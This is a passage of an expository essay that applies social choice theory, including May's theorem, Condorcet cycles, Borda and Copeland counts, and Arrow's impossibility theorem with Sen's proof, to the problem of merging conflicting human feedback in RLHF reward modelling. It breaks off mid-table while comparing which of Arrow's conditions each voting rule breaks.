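# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the choice of a voting rule for human feedback in AI training

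## How can reinforcers' judgments be counted, and why do fair counts disagree?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members hold different opinions. Its best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It shows that no method of merging people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of conditions that each look mild on their own. For decades the theory dealt mostly with elections, committees and welfare economics. Since about 2023 researchers have also applied it to language models, because developers train these models partly on the judgments of many people, who do not always agree on which of two answers is better. Training still has to produce one model, so whatever procedure merges the conflicting judgments works as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it with voting in mind.

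### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

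People enter at the middle step. A reinforcer, also called an annotator, labeller or evaluator, is a person whose judgments are used in training. In the simplest version, the reinforcer sees a prompt and two outputs, which are the model's candidate responses to it, and picks the better one. Developers like this format because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

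The reward model is typically another neural network, and it gives each output a single number, r. The most common way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the numbers to the picks by a formula:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The left side is the probability that a reinforcer prefers output y to output y′. Equal scores correspond to an even split. If 70% of reinforcers prefer y, the gap between the two scores is about 0.85, and at 90% it is about 2.2. Fitting means adjusting all the scores until the predicted shares match people's choices as closely as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step, in which developers reward the language model for high scores and penalise it for drifting too far from where it started.

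Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several methods developers use after a model's initial training on text. The others include instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good replies) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. RLHF mostly governs style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. The voting problem therefore concerns only the part of a model's learning that no program can check, which is also where reasonable people are most likely to differ.

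Suppose seven reinforcers out of ten prefer one output and three prefer the other. If all ten are judging the same fact, such as which of two summaries is more accurate, the three are probably mistaken, and the formula above is a sensible way to average out error. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods treat disagreement this way, assuming a single true reward function that people's answers reflect with some noise.

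An old argument supports majority voting in that situation. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, showed in 1785 that if jurors judge a fact independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Three jurors who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time.

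But the ten reinforcers may instead disagree about whether a chatbot should take sides on a moral question. Then the three have made no mistake for the other seven to correct, so the jury argument doesn't apply. Halpern and colleagues write that reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation". The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and a recorded pick doesn't show whether it was a mistake or a considered disagreement. Developers who fit one reward model to data that mixes the two are therefore holding a kind of vote, and Conitzer and colleagues call the usual way of holding it "rather intransparent or flawed".

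### Two outputs

We can treat this as a voting problem in which each reinforcer ranks the same few outputs for one prompt. A preference profile is the list of every reinforcer's ranking. A voting rule is any procedure that turns each possible profile into a collective result, which may be one winning output, a tied set or a complete ranking. Under pairwise majority, one output beats another if more than half the reinforcers rank it higher.

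No developer has the full profile. Real feedback covers few of the possible comparisons, from a small sample of people, and the reward model has to predict the rest. The theory instead assumes that every ranking is known. This makes it less realistic, but it also means that collecting more data cannot fix any problems that arise under this assumption.

Anonymity is the formal requirement that a voting rule treat reinforcers equally. If two people swap ballots, the result must stay the same, so it can depend only on how many people cast each kind of ballot. A rule that always follows one fixed person breaks anonymity, and so does a rule that counts an expert's ballot twice.

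With only two outputs to choose between, one rule stands out, although the field of possible rules is larger than one might guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry gives the formula. If each of n people votes for one of two options, there are 2ⁿ profiles, and a rule assigns each of them one of three results (a win for either option, or a tie). For three people that already makes 3⁸, or 6,561, different rules. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only one that meets all of these conditions:

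- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible profile.
- Anonymity holds.
- The rule is neutral between the options: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- The rule is positively responsive: if an option is winning or tied, and someone shifts towards it, that option wins outright.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that the result depends only on how many people prefer s1, how many prefer s2 and how many are indifferent. Suppose the two outputs have equal support and the rule declares s1 the winner. If every vote is reversed, s2 must win by neutrality. But the tallies haven't changed, so s1 must still win by anonymity, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a win for s2, so equal support must produce a tie. If one indifferent person then switches to s1, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and s1 wins with a lead of one. It still wins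 as more indifferent people switch to it. Any profile in which s1 leads can be reached from a tie in this way, so s1 wins with any lead, and by neutrality the same holds for s2.

None of the conditions is redundant. *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a set of slides on May's article, gives for each condition a rule that breaks only that condition. Counting one person's vote twice breaks only anonymity. Requiring a two-to-one lead for one option but not the other breaks only neutrality. Declaring a tie unless the vote is unanimous breaks only positive responsiveness. Adopting both options when the vote is tied breaks only the requirement to give a single result.

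A developer might break the neutrality condition on purpose, much as courts do when they presume innocence. For example, the developer could require two thirds of reinforcers to prefer an answer about drug doses before it replaces a refusal. That rule would still treat all reinforcers alike, but it would treat the outputs differently. So majority rule is the one fair rule for two outputs if fairness covers the outputs as well as the people.

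### Three outputs

May thought that the case of two options largely settled the general one, since a group's preferences on every pair would determine its choice from any larger set. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever the group prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Otherwise, the group may choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, and these choices don't determine what it should choose from all three.

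A small numerical example from Abhilash Mishra illustrates the objection. Conitzer and colleagues cite Mishra's 2023 application of Arrow's theorem to RLHF. In the example, three blocs of reinforcers judge three outputs, s1, s2 and s3.

| Share of reinforcers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | s1 | s2 | s3 |
| 45% | s2 | s3 | s1 |
| 25% | s3 | s1 | s2 |

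Suppose there are 100 reinforcers. Voting theorists have proposed dozens of ways to count such ballots. The four below are all anonymous, and none favours an output by name.

Plurality counts first choices and nothing else. Output s2 has 45, s1 has 30 and s3 has 25, so s2 wins.

Instant runoff, also called ranked-choice voting, starts from the same first choices but requires more than half of them. No output has that many here. The rule then removes the output with the fewest first choices, which is s3, and passes its 25 ballots to the next name on each. All 25 of those people rank s1 second. The final count is 55 for s1 and 45 for s2, so s1 wins. (Mishra's text reports these two winners the wrong way round, with s1 as the plurality winner and s2 as the ranked-choice winner. The slip does the example no harm, since the two rules disagree either way.)

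The Borda count gives an output one point for every output that a person ranks below it. With three outputs, a first place earns 2 points, a second earns 1 and a third earns 0.

- s1 gets 2 × 30 + 0 × 45 + 1 × 25 = 85 points.
- s2 gets 1 × 30 + 2 × 45 + 0 × 25 = 120 points.
- s3 gets 0 × 30 + 1 × 45 + 2 × 25 = 95 points.

Output s2 wins again, but Borda puts s3 second and s1 last, while plurality puts s1 second and s3 last. A reward model has to score every output, so the lower places matter too.

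The Copeland rule ranks outputs by how many pairwise majority contests they win. s1 ranks above s2 in the first and third rows of the table, so it wins that contest 55 to 45. s2 ranks above s3 in the first two rows and wins 75 to 25. s3 ranks above s1 in the last two rows and wins 70 to 30. Each output has one win and one loss, so the Copeland rule returns a three-way tie.

### The circle in the example

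Those three contests form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer s1 to s2, s2 to s3, and s3 to s1. Mishra does not mention this. The example therefore has no Condorcet winner, which is an output that beats every other output by pairwise majority. A developer who trains towards any of the three goes against a majority: 70% prefer s3 to s1, 75% prefer s2 to s3, and 55% prefer s1 to s2.

Condorcet described the phenomenon in 1785, in the same *Essay* that contains his jury result. His example was more complicated than the one textbooks now use, in which three equal groups hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The paradox is that the majorities form a circle even though every ballot in the table above is a consistent ranking. This happens because each majority is a different coalition: the 30 and the 25 prefer s1 to s2, the 30 and the 45 prefer s2 to s3, and the 45 and the 25 prefer s3 to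 s1.

In the version with three equal groups, no rule that is both anonymous and neutral can name a single winner. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A on every ballot, the ABC ballots become BCA, the BCA ballots become CAB, and the CAB ballots become ABC, so there are as many ballots of each kind as before. Anonymity then requires the result to stay the same, while neutrality requires it to change with the names, and only a three-way tie satisfies both. Mishra's blocs are of unequal size, so this argument does not apply to them. A rule can pick a single winner there without favouring anyone, but it needs a ground for the choice beyond anonymity and neutrality.

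If the pairwise votes are held one after another and the loser is dropped each time, the result in Mishra's example depends entirely on the order of the votes. If s1 faces s2 first, s1 wins and then loses to s3. If s2 faces s3 first, s2 wins and then loses to s1. If s3 faces s1 first, s3 wins and then loses to s2. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner, even though an honest majority decides every vote.

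The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* entry describes a case with three voters and four candidates in which a moderator, only by choosing the order of majority votes, gets candidate D elected although all three voters prefer B to D.

### Why the counts come apart

Each rule uses a different part of the ballots. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff also uses lower choices, but only from people whose favourite has been eliminated. In Mishra's example, the 45 people who put s2 first also prefer s3 to s1, but that preference is never counted. As a result, s1 can win even though 70% of the reinforcers rank s3 above it.

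Borda and Copeland can both use the same pairwise tallies. An output's Borda score is the sum of its votes across all its head-to-head contests, so s2 scores 120, with 45 votes against s1 and 75 against s3. Copeland uses only the winner of each contest and ignores the margin. The big win of s2 over s3 therefore adds a lot to its Borda score, but under Copeland it counts the same as any other win.

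The rules disagree less in Mishra's example than it might seem. Plurality and Borda pick s2, Copeland picks no single winner, and only instant runoff picks s1. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which each of the three options wins under some well-known rule. In it, 4 voters rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. Plurality picks B with 9 first places. Instant runoff removes C and picks A by 12 to 11. Borda picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.

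That profile also contains a cycle, but fair counts can disagree even without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its account of voting with 21 voters and four candidates: 3 voters rank them ABCD, 5 rank them ACBD, 7 rank them BDCA and 6 rank them CBDA. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival head to head. But plurality picks A, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last, and Borda picks B, by 44 points to C's 38.

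The disagreement over whether B or C should win in that example goes back to Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, and it is still unresolved. The argument for choosing a Condorcet winner is that no other option can beat it in a head-to-head majority vote, so no majority can point to a specific option it would have preferred.

The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda's rule using one of Condorcet's own examples. It has 81 voters, and A beats B by 41 to 40 and also beats C, but B has the most Borda points. Saari observes that 33 of these voters form balanced cycles, in which every candidate is in the same position as every other, and he argues that their votes should cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 20 rank A above B above C and 28 rank B above A above C, so by his argument B is the clear choice.

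The same cancellation works on Mishra's example. Removing 25 reinforcers from each bloc leaves 5 who rank s1, s2, s3 and 20 who rank s2, s3, s1. Among these 25, s2 wins comfortably.

The two sides disagree about whether the cancelling is legitimate. A defender of Condorcet would reply that the 33 voters did express a preference between A and B, and that discarding them overturns a real majority, even if only of one vote. No rule can satisfy both sides, because Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that a rule cannot both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and keep the same winners when someone adds a balanced cycle of voters.

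### Adding conditions until one rule is left

With three outputs, May's conditions still exclude some voting rules, but they no longer single out one. All four rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality, but not all satisfy positive responsiveness, even in the weak form that Holliday and Pacuit (2023) use in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. That form requires a winning or tied option to become the sole winner if one person moves it from the bottom of their ballot to the top. Plurality and Borda meet this requirement, but Copeland does not, because in Mishra's example one such change would leave all three majorities, and therefore the three-way tie, in place.

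Instant runoff also fails, and in a more disturbing way, because extra support can turn a winner into a loser. Suppose 6 of 17 voters rank the options ABC, 5 rank them CAB, 4 rank them BCA and 2 rank them BAC. C goes out first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, B goes out instead, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Here A moves up from second place, but in other profiles the same thing happens when A moves up from last place.

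To get back to a single rule, one has to add conditions, and Holliday and Pacuit add two main ones. The first is that a new voter who ranks an option first should never cause that option to lose. The second is that if an option was the sole winner before a new option entered, and beats the newcomer head to head, it should still win unless the newcomer does. Together with May's conditions and two technical ones, these single out, apart from ties, a rule called Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. In Mishra's example, s1's worst defeat is by 40 votes, s3's is by 50 and s2's is by 10, so Minimax also picks s2.

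This result shows that the choice among rules need not be arbitrary. But other theorists have found other sets of conditions that lead uniquely to Borda, plurality, Copeland or instant runoff, and Holliday and Pacuit leave open which set is right. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, calls the choice of method "itself a value judgment", which seems right. With the theorems, people can make that judgment about the conditions, which are easier to argue about than the rules themselves.

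A developer using RLHF cannot report a cycle and leave the judgment for later, because the reward model gives each output a single score, and these scores cannot form a cycle. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% majority for s1 over s2 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.20, a 75% majority for s2 over s3 to a gap of 1.10, and a 70% majority for s3 over s1 to a gap of 0.85. The gaps around the cycle would have to add up to zero, but they add up to about 2.15. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so the fitted scores will go against at least one of them. In idealised conditions they follow the Borda order, as Halpern and colleagues show.

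The winner can depend on which outputs are compared. Without s3, all four rules choose s1, which is preferred to s2 by 55 to 45, as May's theorem would lead us to expect. With s3 included, plurality and Borda choose s2, and Copeland produces a tie. Adding s3 has changed the collective order of s1 and s2 even though nobody has changed their mind about those two, which violates one of Arrow's conditions.

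## What does Arrow's theorem say, and why is it true?

Holliday and Pacuit added conditions until only one voting rule was left. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) compares this method to brinkmanship, because each new condition eliminates some rules and one has to stop just before eliminating the last. Arrow's five conditions together eliminate every rule, although for any four of them there is a rule that meets those four.

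Arrow found the result in the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Scholars there were applying game theory to conflicts between states, and the philosopher Olaf Helmer wondered how a country could have preferences like an individual player. The first published version, Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), gives the proof for two people and three alternatives. The book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951, and people usually date the theorem to that year. Its second edition, in 1963, corrected a flaw that Julian Blau had found and simplified the conditions to the ones textbooks now use.

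### The exact statement

Take one prompt, at least three outputs, and a finite number of reinforcers (at least two). Each reinforcer ranks the outputs. The ranking may contain ties, but it must be complete, so that it covers every pair, and transitive. A voting rule takes the whole profile and returns a collective verdict on every pair of outputs. Arrow's conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
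- Collective ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, perhaps with ties.
- Pareto: if every reinforcer strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if each reinforcer ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of x and y is also the same in both.
- No dictator: there is no reinforcer whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference in every profile.

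Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five. Put another way, any rule that meets the first four has a dictator.

Sources count the conditions differently, but the theorem is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists these five. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) lists four, because its definition of a rule already implies the domain condition.

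Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two outputs, because a cycle needs at least three. The impossibility still holds with more than three outputs, because a rule that met the conditions for ten could also be used to order three.

The theorem also holds the outputs and the people fixed, while a developer needs one procedure for many prompts and a changing pool of reinforcers. The theorem still seems relevant to training because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, if no good method exists for one fixed set of options and people, presumably none would work repeatedly as they change.

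### Four conditions in a training process

A developer chooses the training procedure before knowing how the reinforcers will rank the outputs. Arrow defended unrestricted domain on the same ground, arguing that if we don't want to assume anything about people's tastes in advance, the rule has to work for any tastes they might have. Three outputs can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so even three reinforcers can produce 13³, or 2,197, profiles.

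The condition is too strong when some of those profiles cannot arise. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about their own slice, the rule doesn't need to handle someone who wants less. But for questions about tone, politics or morals, it would be hard to rule out rankings in advance.

Of Arrow's conditions, collective ordering is the hardest to avoid in RLHF, because a reward model's scores cannot form a cycle. A developer who trains on a single score therefore adopts the condition, although economists have disputed whether groups should have to meet it. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had taken a property of individual choice and demanded it of groups. Arrow later defended the condition on the grounds that transitivity makes the group's final choice independent of the path it takes. In the 30/45/25 example, where majorities form a cycle, the order of the votes decided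 the winner.

Pareto requires that if all reinforcers prefer one output, the reward model scores it higher. Arrow derived this condition in 1950 from weaker-looking assumptions. One is that raising an output in people's rankings never lowers it in the collective ranking. Another is that for any x and y, there is some profile for which the collective ranking places x above y. If we take such a profile and move x to the top of everyone's ranking, x stays above y in the collective ranking, by the first assumption. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by IIA the collective ranking must also place x above y in every other profile where everyone prefers x to y.

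A developer might sometimes want to break even this condition, for example if all the reinforcers preferred a flattering answer to an accurate one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen has argued that unanimous preference is sometimes not enough to support a moral judgment. But a developer who overrules a unanimous panel is replacing its judgments rather than merging them, so the condition seems fair to impose on a voting rule.

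The ban on dictators is the easiest condition to accept. Hiring a hundred reinforcers and then always following the same one would be odd. The condition excludes only this extreme case, so it permits a rule that gives two people nearly all the influence.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

IIA is the condition that familiar voting rules break, and the 30/45/25 example shows how. Suppose the 45 reinforcers who ranked s3 second come to like it less and move it to last place.

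| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 reinforcers | s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 |
| 45 reinforcers | s2, s3, s1 | s2, s1, s3 |
| 25 reinforcers | s3, s1, s2 | s3, s1, s2 |
| Borda points for s1 | 85 | 130 |
| Borda points for s2 | 120 | 120 |
| Borda points for s3 | 95 | 50 |

The same 55 people still prefer s1 to s2, and the other 45 still prefer s2. Yet the Borda count, which had s2 ahead by 120 to 85, now has s1 ahead by 130 to 120. s1 gained 45 points because 45 people now rank something below it.

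The other three rules from the earlier comparison also break IIA, because each can change how it ranks s1 against s2 even when no one changes their own ranking of the two. The same change as before moves Copeland from a three-way tie to the order s1, s2, s3. Under plurality, s2 leads s1 by 45 to 30, but if the 25 who rank s3 first swap it with s1, their second choice, s1 leads by 55 to 45. Instant runoff puts s1 first, but if the 30 who rank s1 first move s3 above it, s1 has no first choices left and falls below s2.

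IIA is appealing for training because reinforcers compare whichever outputs the model happened to generate. A developer would like the verdict on two answers to reflect what people think of those answers, not their opinion of a third that came up by chance. Under Borda, a third answer can reverse the verdict. If s1 and s2 are the only answers, s1 wins by 55 to 45. If a slightly worse copy of s2 is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, s2 wins by 145 to 110.

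Arrow defended the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote. He argued that we should strike that name from the ballots and count the remaining ones, since otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. The 1950 article gives an example in which three voters rank four candidates, who get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and one ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If we remove y, whom all three voters rank below x, and give 3, 2 and 1 points for the three remaining places, x and z tie on 7.

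The story doesn't quite fit the condition, because a candidate's death changes the options while preferences stay the same, whereas IIA keeps the options fixed and lets preferences change. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether Arrow confused the two.

IIA is closely related to the requirement that removing one output never changes the order of the others. If removing s3 never changed the order of s1 and s2, that order could depend only on how people rank s1 against s2, and IIA would hold. So any rule that violates IIA will, in some profile, reorder two outputs when a third is removed.

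The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects to the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, it seems right that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also rules out considering what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Arrow's other argument, that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, doesn't apply to Nader either.

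Mackie has a point, because a third output can carry information. People who rank s3 between s2 and s1 may prefer one of those two to the other more strongly than people who rank them next to each other, and Borda in effect treats the position of s3 as evidence of that strength. How good the evidence is depends on what s3 is. If s3 is only a rewording of s2, its place in the middle doesn't indicate a stronger preference. The case for IIA is therefore strongest where the list of outputs is haphazard, as it tends to be when a model generates them.

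Another argument for IIA is that violating it can reward dishonest voting. If the right-hand column of the table holds everyone's true ranking, the Borda count picks s1. But if the 45 pretend to like s1 least, as in the left-hand column, they get their favourite, s2. Borda reportedly answered this complaint by saying that his scheme was for honest people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Iain McLean's view that voting methods ought to satisfy IIA for this reason, and that proofs of a later result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, systematically connect strategic voting with violations of IIA.

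### Luce's condition of the same name

Researchers who model choices use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing x rather than y stay the same whatever other options are available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee from a menu of two, they should still do so when the menu also has juice.

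The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of a model with this property. In the general version, the chance of choosing x from a set is e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all options in the set. The odds of x against y are then e^(r(x) − r(y)), which depend only on the scores of x and y.

Luce's condition is a hypothesis about how people choose, and data can refute it. The 30/45/25 group is a counterexample if everyone picks their favourite. Without s3, the group splits 55 to 45 between s1 and s2. With s3 available, the split is 30 to 45, so the odds of choosing s1 over s2 fall from 1.22 to 0.67. Arrow's condition is a requirement on the rule that merges people's rankings, not a prediction about their behaviour.

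Neither condition implies the other. Pairwise majority satisfies Arrow's condition in every population, including this one. A Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies Luce's condition by construction, but in the idealised case its scores follow the Borda order, and Borda violates Arrow's condition. In papers on reward models, "the IIA assumption" can refer to either condition.

### Why ties do not solve the problem

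Arrow's two-person proof shows why a rule can't respect everyone by declaring a tie wherever people disagree. Suppose one reinforcer ranks the outputs s1, s2, s3 and the other ranks them s3, s1, s2. Both prefer s1 to s2, so by Pareto s1 goes above s2. They disagree about s2 and s3, and about s1 and s3, so the rule declares both pairs tied. By transitivity s1 must then tie with s2, which contradicts placing s1 above s2.

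So somebody has to win at least one of the disagreements. The general proof shows how much follows from winning one.

### The proof

The proof below follows Sen's approach, which Steve Goldman reproduces in his lecture notes *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1998). We assume that a rule meets the first four conditions and show that it has a dictator.

The proof relies mainly on two definitions. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, whatever anyone else thinks. A group is almost decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y and everyone outside prefers y to x. Almost decisive is the weaker property because it applies only when everyone outside the group has the opposite preference.

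Because of IIA, a single profile is enough to establish the weaker property. If the collective ranking puts x above y in one profile where everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, it must do so in every profile with the same split on x and y.

#### Step 1: power over one pair spreads to every pair

Suppose a group G is almost decisive for s1 over s2. Unrestricted domain allows us to pick any profile we like and demand a collective ranking for it, so consider this one:

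| | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Members of G | s1, then s2, then s3 |
| Everyone else | s2 first, with s1 and s3 below it in any order |

G is almost decisive, and it prefers s1 to s2 while everyone else prefers s2 to s1, so s1 ranks above s2. Everyone prefers s2 to s3, so s2 ranks above s3 by Pareto. By transitivity, s1 ranks above s3.

We let the outsiders rank s1 and s3 in any order, and by IIA the position of s2 doesn't affect the collective order of those two. So whenever everyone in G prefers s1 to s3, the collective ranking puts s1 above s3, which means G is fully decisive for s1 over s3.

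In a second profile, the members of G rank s3 first, then s1, then s2. Everyone else puts s1 last and orders s2 and s3 as they please. The collective ranking puts s3 above s1 by Pareto and s1 above s2 because G is almost decisive for s1 over s2, so it puts s3 above s2 by transitivity. Everyone outside G could again rank s2 and s3 either way, so by IIA G is decisive for s3 over s2.

The first argument replaces the losing output and the second replaces the winning one, so we can reach every pair by alternating them. We go from s1 over s2 to s1 over s3 (new loser), then to s2 over s3 (new winner), then to s2 over s1 (new loser). The other pairs follow in the same way, including those with a fourth or fifth output. A group that is almost decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for all of them.

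This is the most surprising step, because none of the conditions requires the rule to treat all pairs alike. Under IIA, a rule can require a two-thirds majority for one pair and a bare majority for another. But suppose a developer gives a panel of doctors the final say on whether one medical answer ranks above another, even if all the other reinforcers disagree. If the rule meets the first four conditions, the panel controls the ranking of every pair of outputs to that prompt, including pairs that differ only in politeness.

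#### Step 2: a decisive group contains a smaller one

Let G be decisive for every pair and have at least two members. Split it into two parts, A and B, with at least one person in each. Let C be everyone outside G, if there is anyone. Now take the following profile, which Starr and Moon (2010) also use in their lecture notes:

| | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| A | s1, s2, s3 |
| B | s2, s3, s1 |
| C | s3, s1, s2 |

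This is the pattern of Condorcet's paradox, and of the 30/45/25 example if A is the 30, B the 45 and C the 25.

Everyone in A and B prefers s2 to s3, and A and B are together decisive, so s2 goes above s3 in the collective ranking. This ranking is complete, so it must also compare s1 with s3.

Suppose it puts s1 above s3. A prefers s1 to s3, while everyone else (B and C) prefers s3 to s1, so A is almost decisive for s1 over s3 by IIA. By step 1, A is then decisive for every pair.

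Suppose instead that s1 is not above s3, so s3 is above s1 or level with it. Since s2 is above s3, transitivity puts s2 above s1. B prefers s2 to s1, while A and C prefer s1. This time B has won against everyone else, and by the same reasoning B is decisive for every pair.

Either way, one part of G is decisive on its own. If the 75 reinforcers in A and B are decisive in our example, then either the 30 can overrule the other 70 or the 45 can overrule the other 55.

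Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that step 1 uses transitivity only for strict preferences. Step 2 needs full transitivity, because we must be able to conclude that s2 is above s1 when s2 is above s3 and s3 is tied with s1. A rule that is transitive only for strict preferences can avoid a dictator, but it then gives power to an oligarchy in which each member has a veto.

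#### Step 3: the group shrinks to one person

By Pareto, all the reinforcers together are decisive for every pair. By step 2, some smaller group among them is also decisive, and so is some smaller group within that one. With 100 reinforcers, we reach a single person after at most 99 rounds. That person is decisive for every pair, and is therefore a dictator. The theorem needs a finite number of people because an infinite group could keep shrinking without ever reaching one person.

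#### Where familiar rules part from the proof

Pairwise majority satisfies step 1, because any group of more than half the reinforcers is decisive for every pair. It fails at step 2, which requires transitivity, because it produces a cycle in the 30/45/25 profile.

Borda fails earlier in the proof. In the original profile it ranks s2 above s1, although 45 people prefer s2 and the other 55 prefer s1. If IIA held, this result would make the 45 almost decisive for s2 over s1, and by step 1 they would be decisive over every pair. They are not, because the result depended on where they ranked s3. If they move s3 to the bottom, Borda ranks s1 above s2.

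Equivalently, if a rule handles every profile, satisfies Pareto and IIA, and has no dictator, then its result must be intransitive for some profile. In this form, the theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox from majority voting to all such rules. The economist Massimo D'Antoni recently proved this version directly for rankings without ties.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend D'Antoni's proof to rankings with ties. They also show that some profile produces a cycle through all the outputs, which is a stronger result than a cycle among only some of them. With ten outputs and a cycle among three, one of the other seven might still beat everything else, and a developer could train towards it. A cycle through all ten leaves no such output and no overall ranking to recover.

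### What a dictator is

Arrow's dictator is a feature of the rule. The definition covers every profile that could arise, so no single vote can reveal one.

If a majority vote ends 51 to 49, each of the 51 cast a deciding vote in the everyday sense, because the result would have been a tie if any one of them had switched. But none of them is a dictator, because each would have lost if enough of the other 99 had voted differently.

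A voter can also get their way on every pair in one profile without being a dictator. In the original 30/45/25 profile, the Borda order is s2, s3, s1, which is how the 45 ranked the outputs. After those 45 demote s3, the Borda order is s1, s2, s3, which is how the 30 ranked them. Each bloc wins on every pair in one profile but not in the other, so neither contains a dictator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Zelig who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. Zelig joins a committee of three that decides by majority. Someone always agrees with him, so he is always on the winning side and fits the formal definition of a dictator, even though he only follows others. The case depends on limiting which profiles can occur. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator also prevails in profiles where he disagrees with everyone else about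 every pair.

When the dictator is indifferent between two outputs, other people's preferences may decide how those outputs are ranked. Mishra's claim that a rule meeting the other conditions must give one reinforcer all the decision-making authority is therefore slightly too strong.

The theorem also doesn't imply that one annotator is secretly steering a trained model. The proof assumes that the rule meets the first four conditions, then finds a dictator by considering what the rule would do in profiles that may never occur. A training procedure with no dictator must break at least one of those four conditions. If such a procedure turns every possible profile into a single set of scores, it satisfies the first two, so it must break Pareto or IIA.

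## Does the theorem show that no rule treats every reinforcer equally?

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that "there is no unique voting rule" for RLHF that treats each reinforcer equally. This could mean that no rule treats reinforcers equally, or that many rules do and nothing singles one out. Mishra probably means that many rules do, since the same paper suggests that all developers agree on one of them. But the sentence is easy to read the other way, and Arrow's theorem alone doesn't establish either claim.

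### Equal treatment and the ban on dictators

None of Arrow's five conditions requires a rule to treat reinforcers equally. The closest is the ban on dictators, but Mishra concedes in a footnote that this is a weak constraint, because a rule that gave all the power to two reinforcers would satisfy it. Mishra adds that a truly democratic procedure has to give all reinforcers the same weight.

A voting rule treats people equally, in the formal sense called anonymity, if swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. An anonymous rule for two or more people cannot have a dictator. Suppose Ann is a dictator who prefers s1 to s2, and Ben prefers s2 to s1. The collective ranking puts s1 above s2. If they swap ballots, the collective ranking follows Ann's new ballot and puts s2 above s1, so the swap changes the result. A rule can have no dictator and still not be anonymous, such as one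 that counts Ann's ballot twice on a panel of 100.

So it is false that no rule treats reinforcers equally. Plurality, instant runoff, Borda, Copeland and pairwise majority are all anonymous. What does follow from Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more outputs, no anonymous rule can also satisfy Pareto and IIA and return a transitive ranking for every profile. Each rule in this table breaks exactly one of Arrow's conditions:

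| Rule | Anonymous? | What it breaks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise majority | Yes | Transitivity | In the 30/45/25 profile, s1 beats s2, s2 beats s3 and s3 beats s1 |
| Borda count | Yes | IIA | s2 drops below s1 when 45 reinforcers demote s3 |
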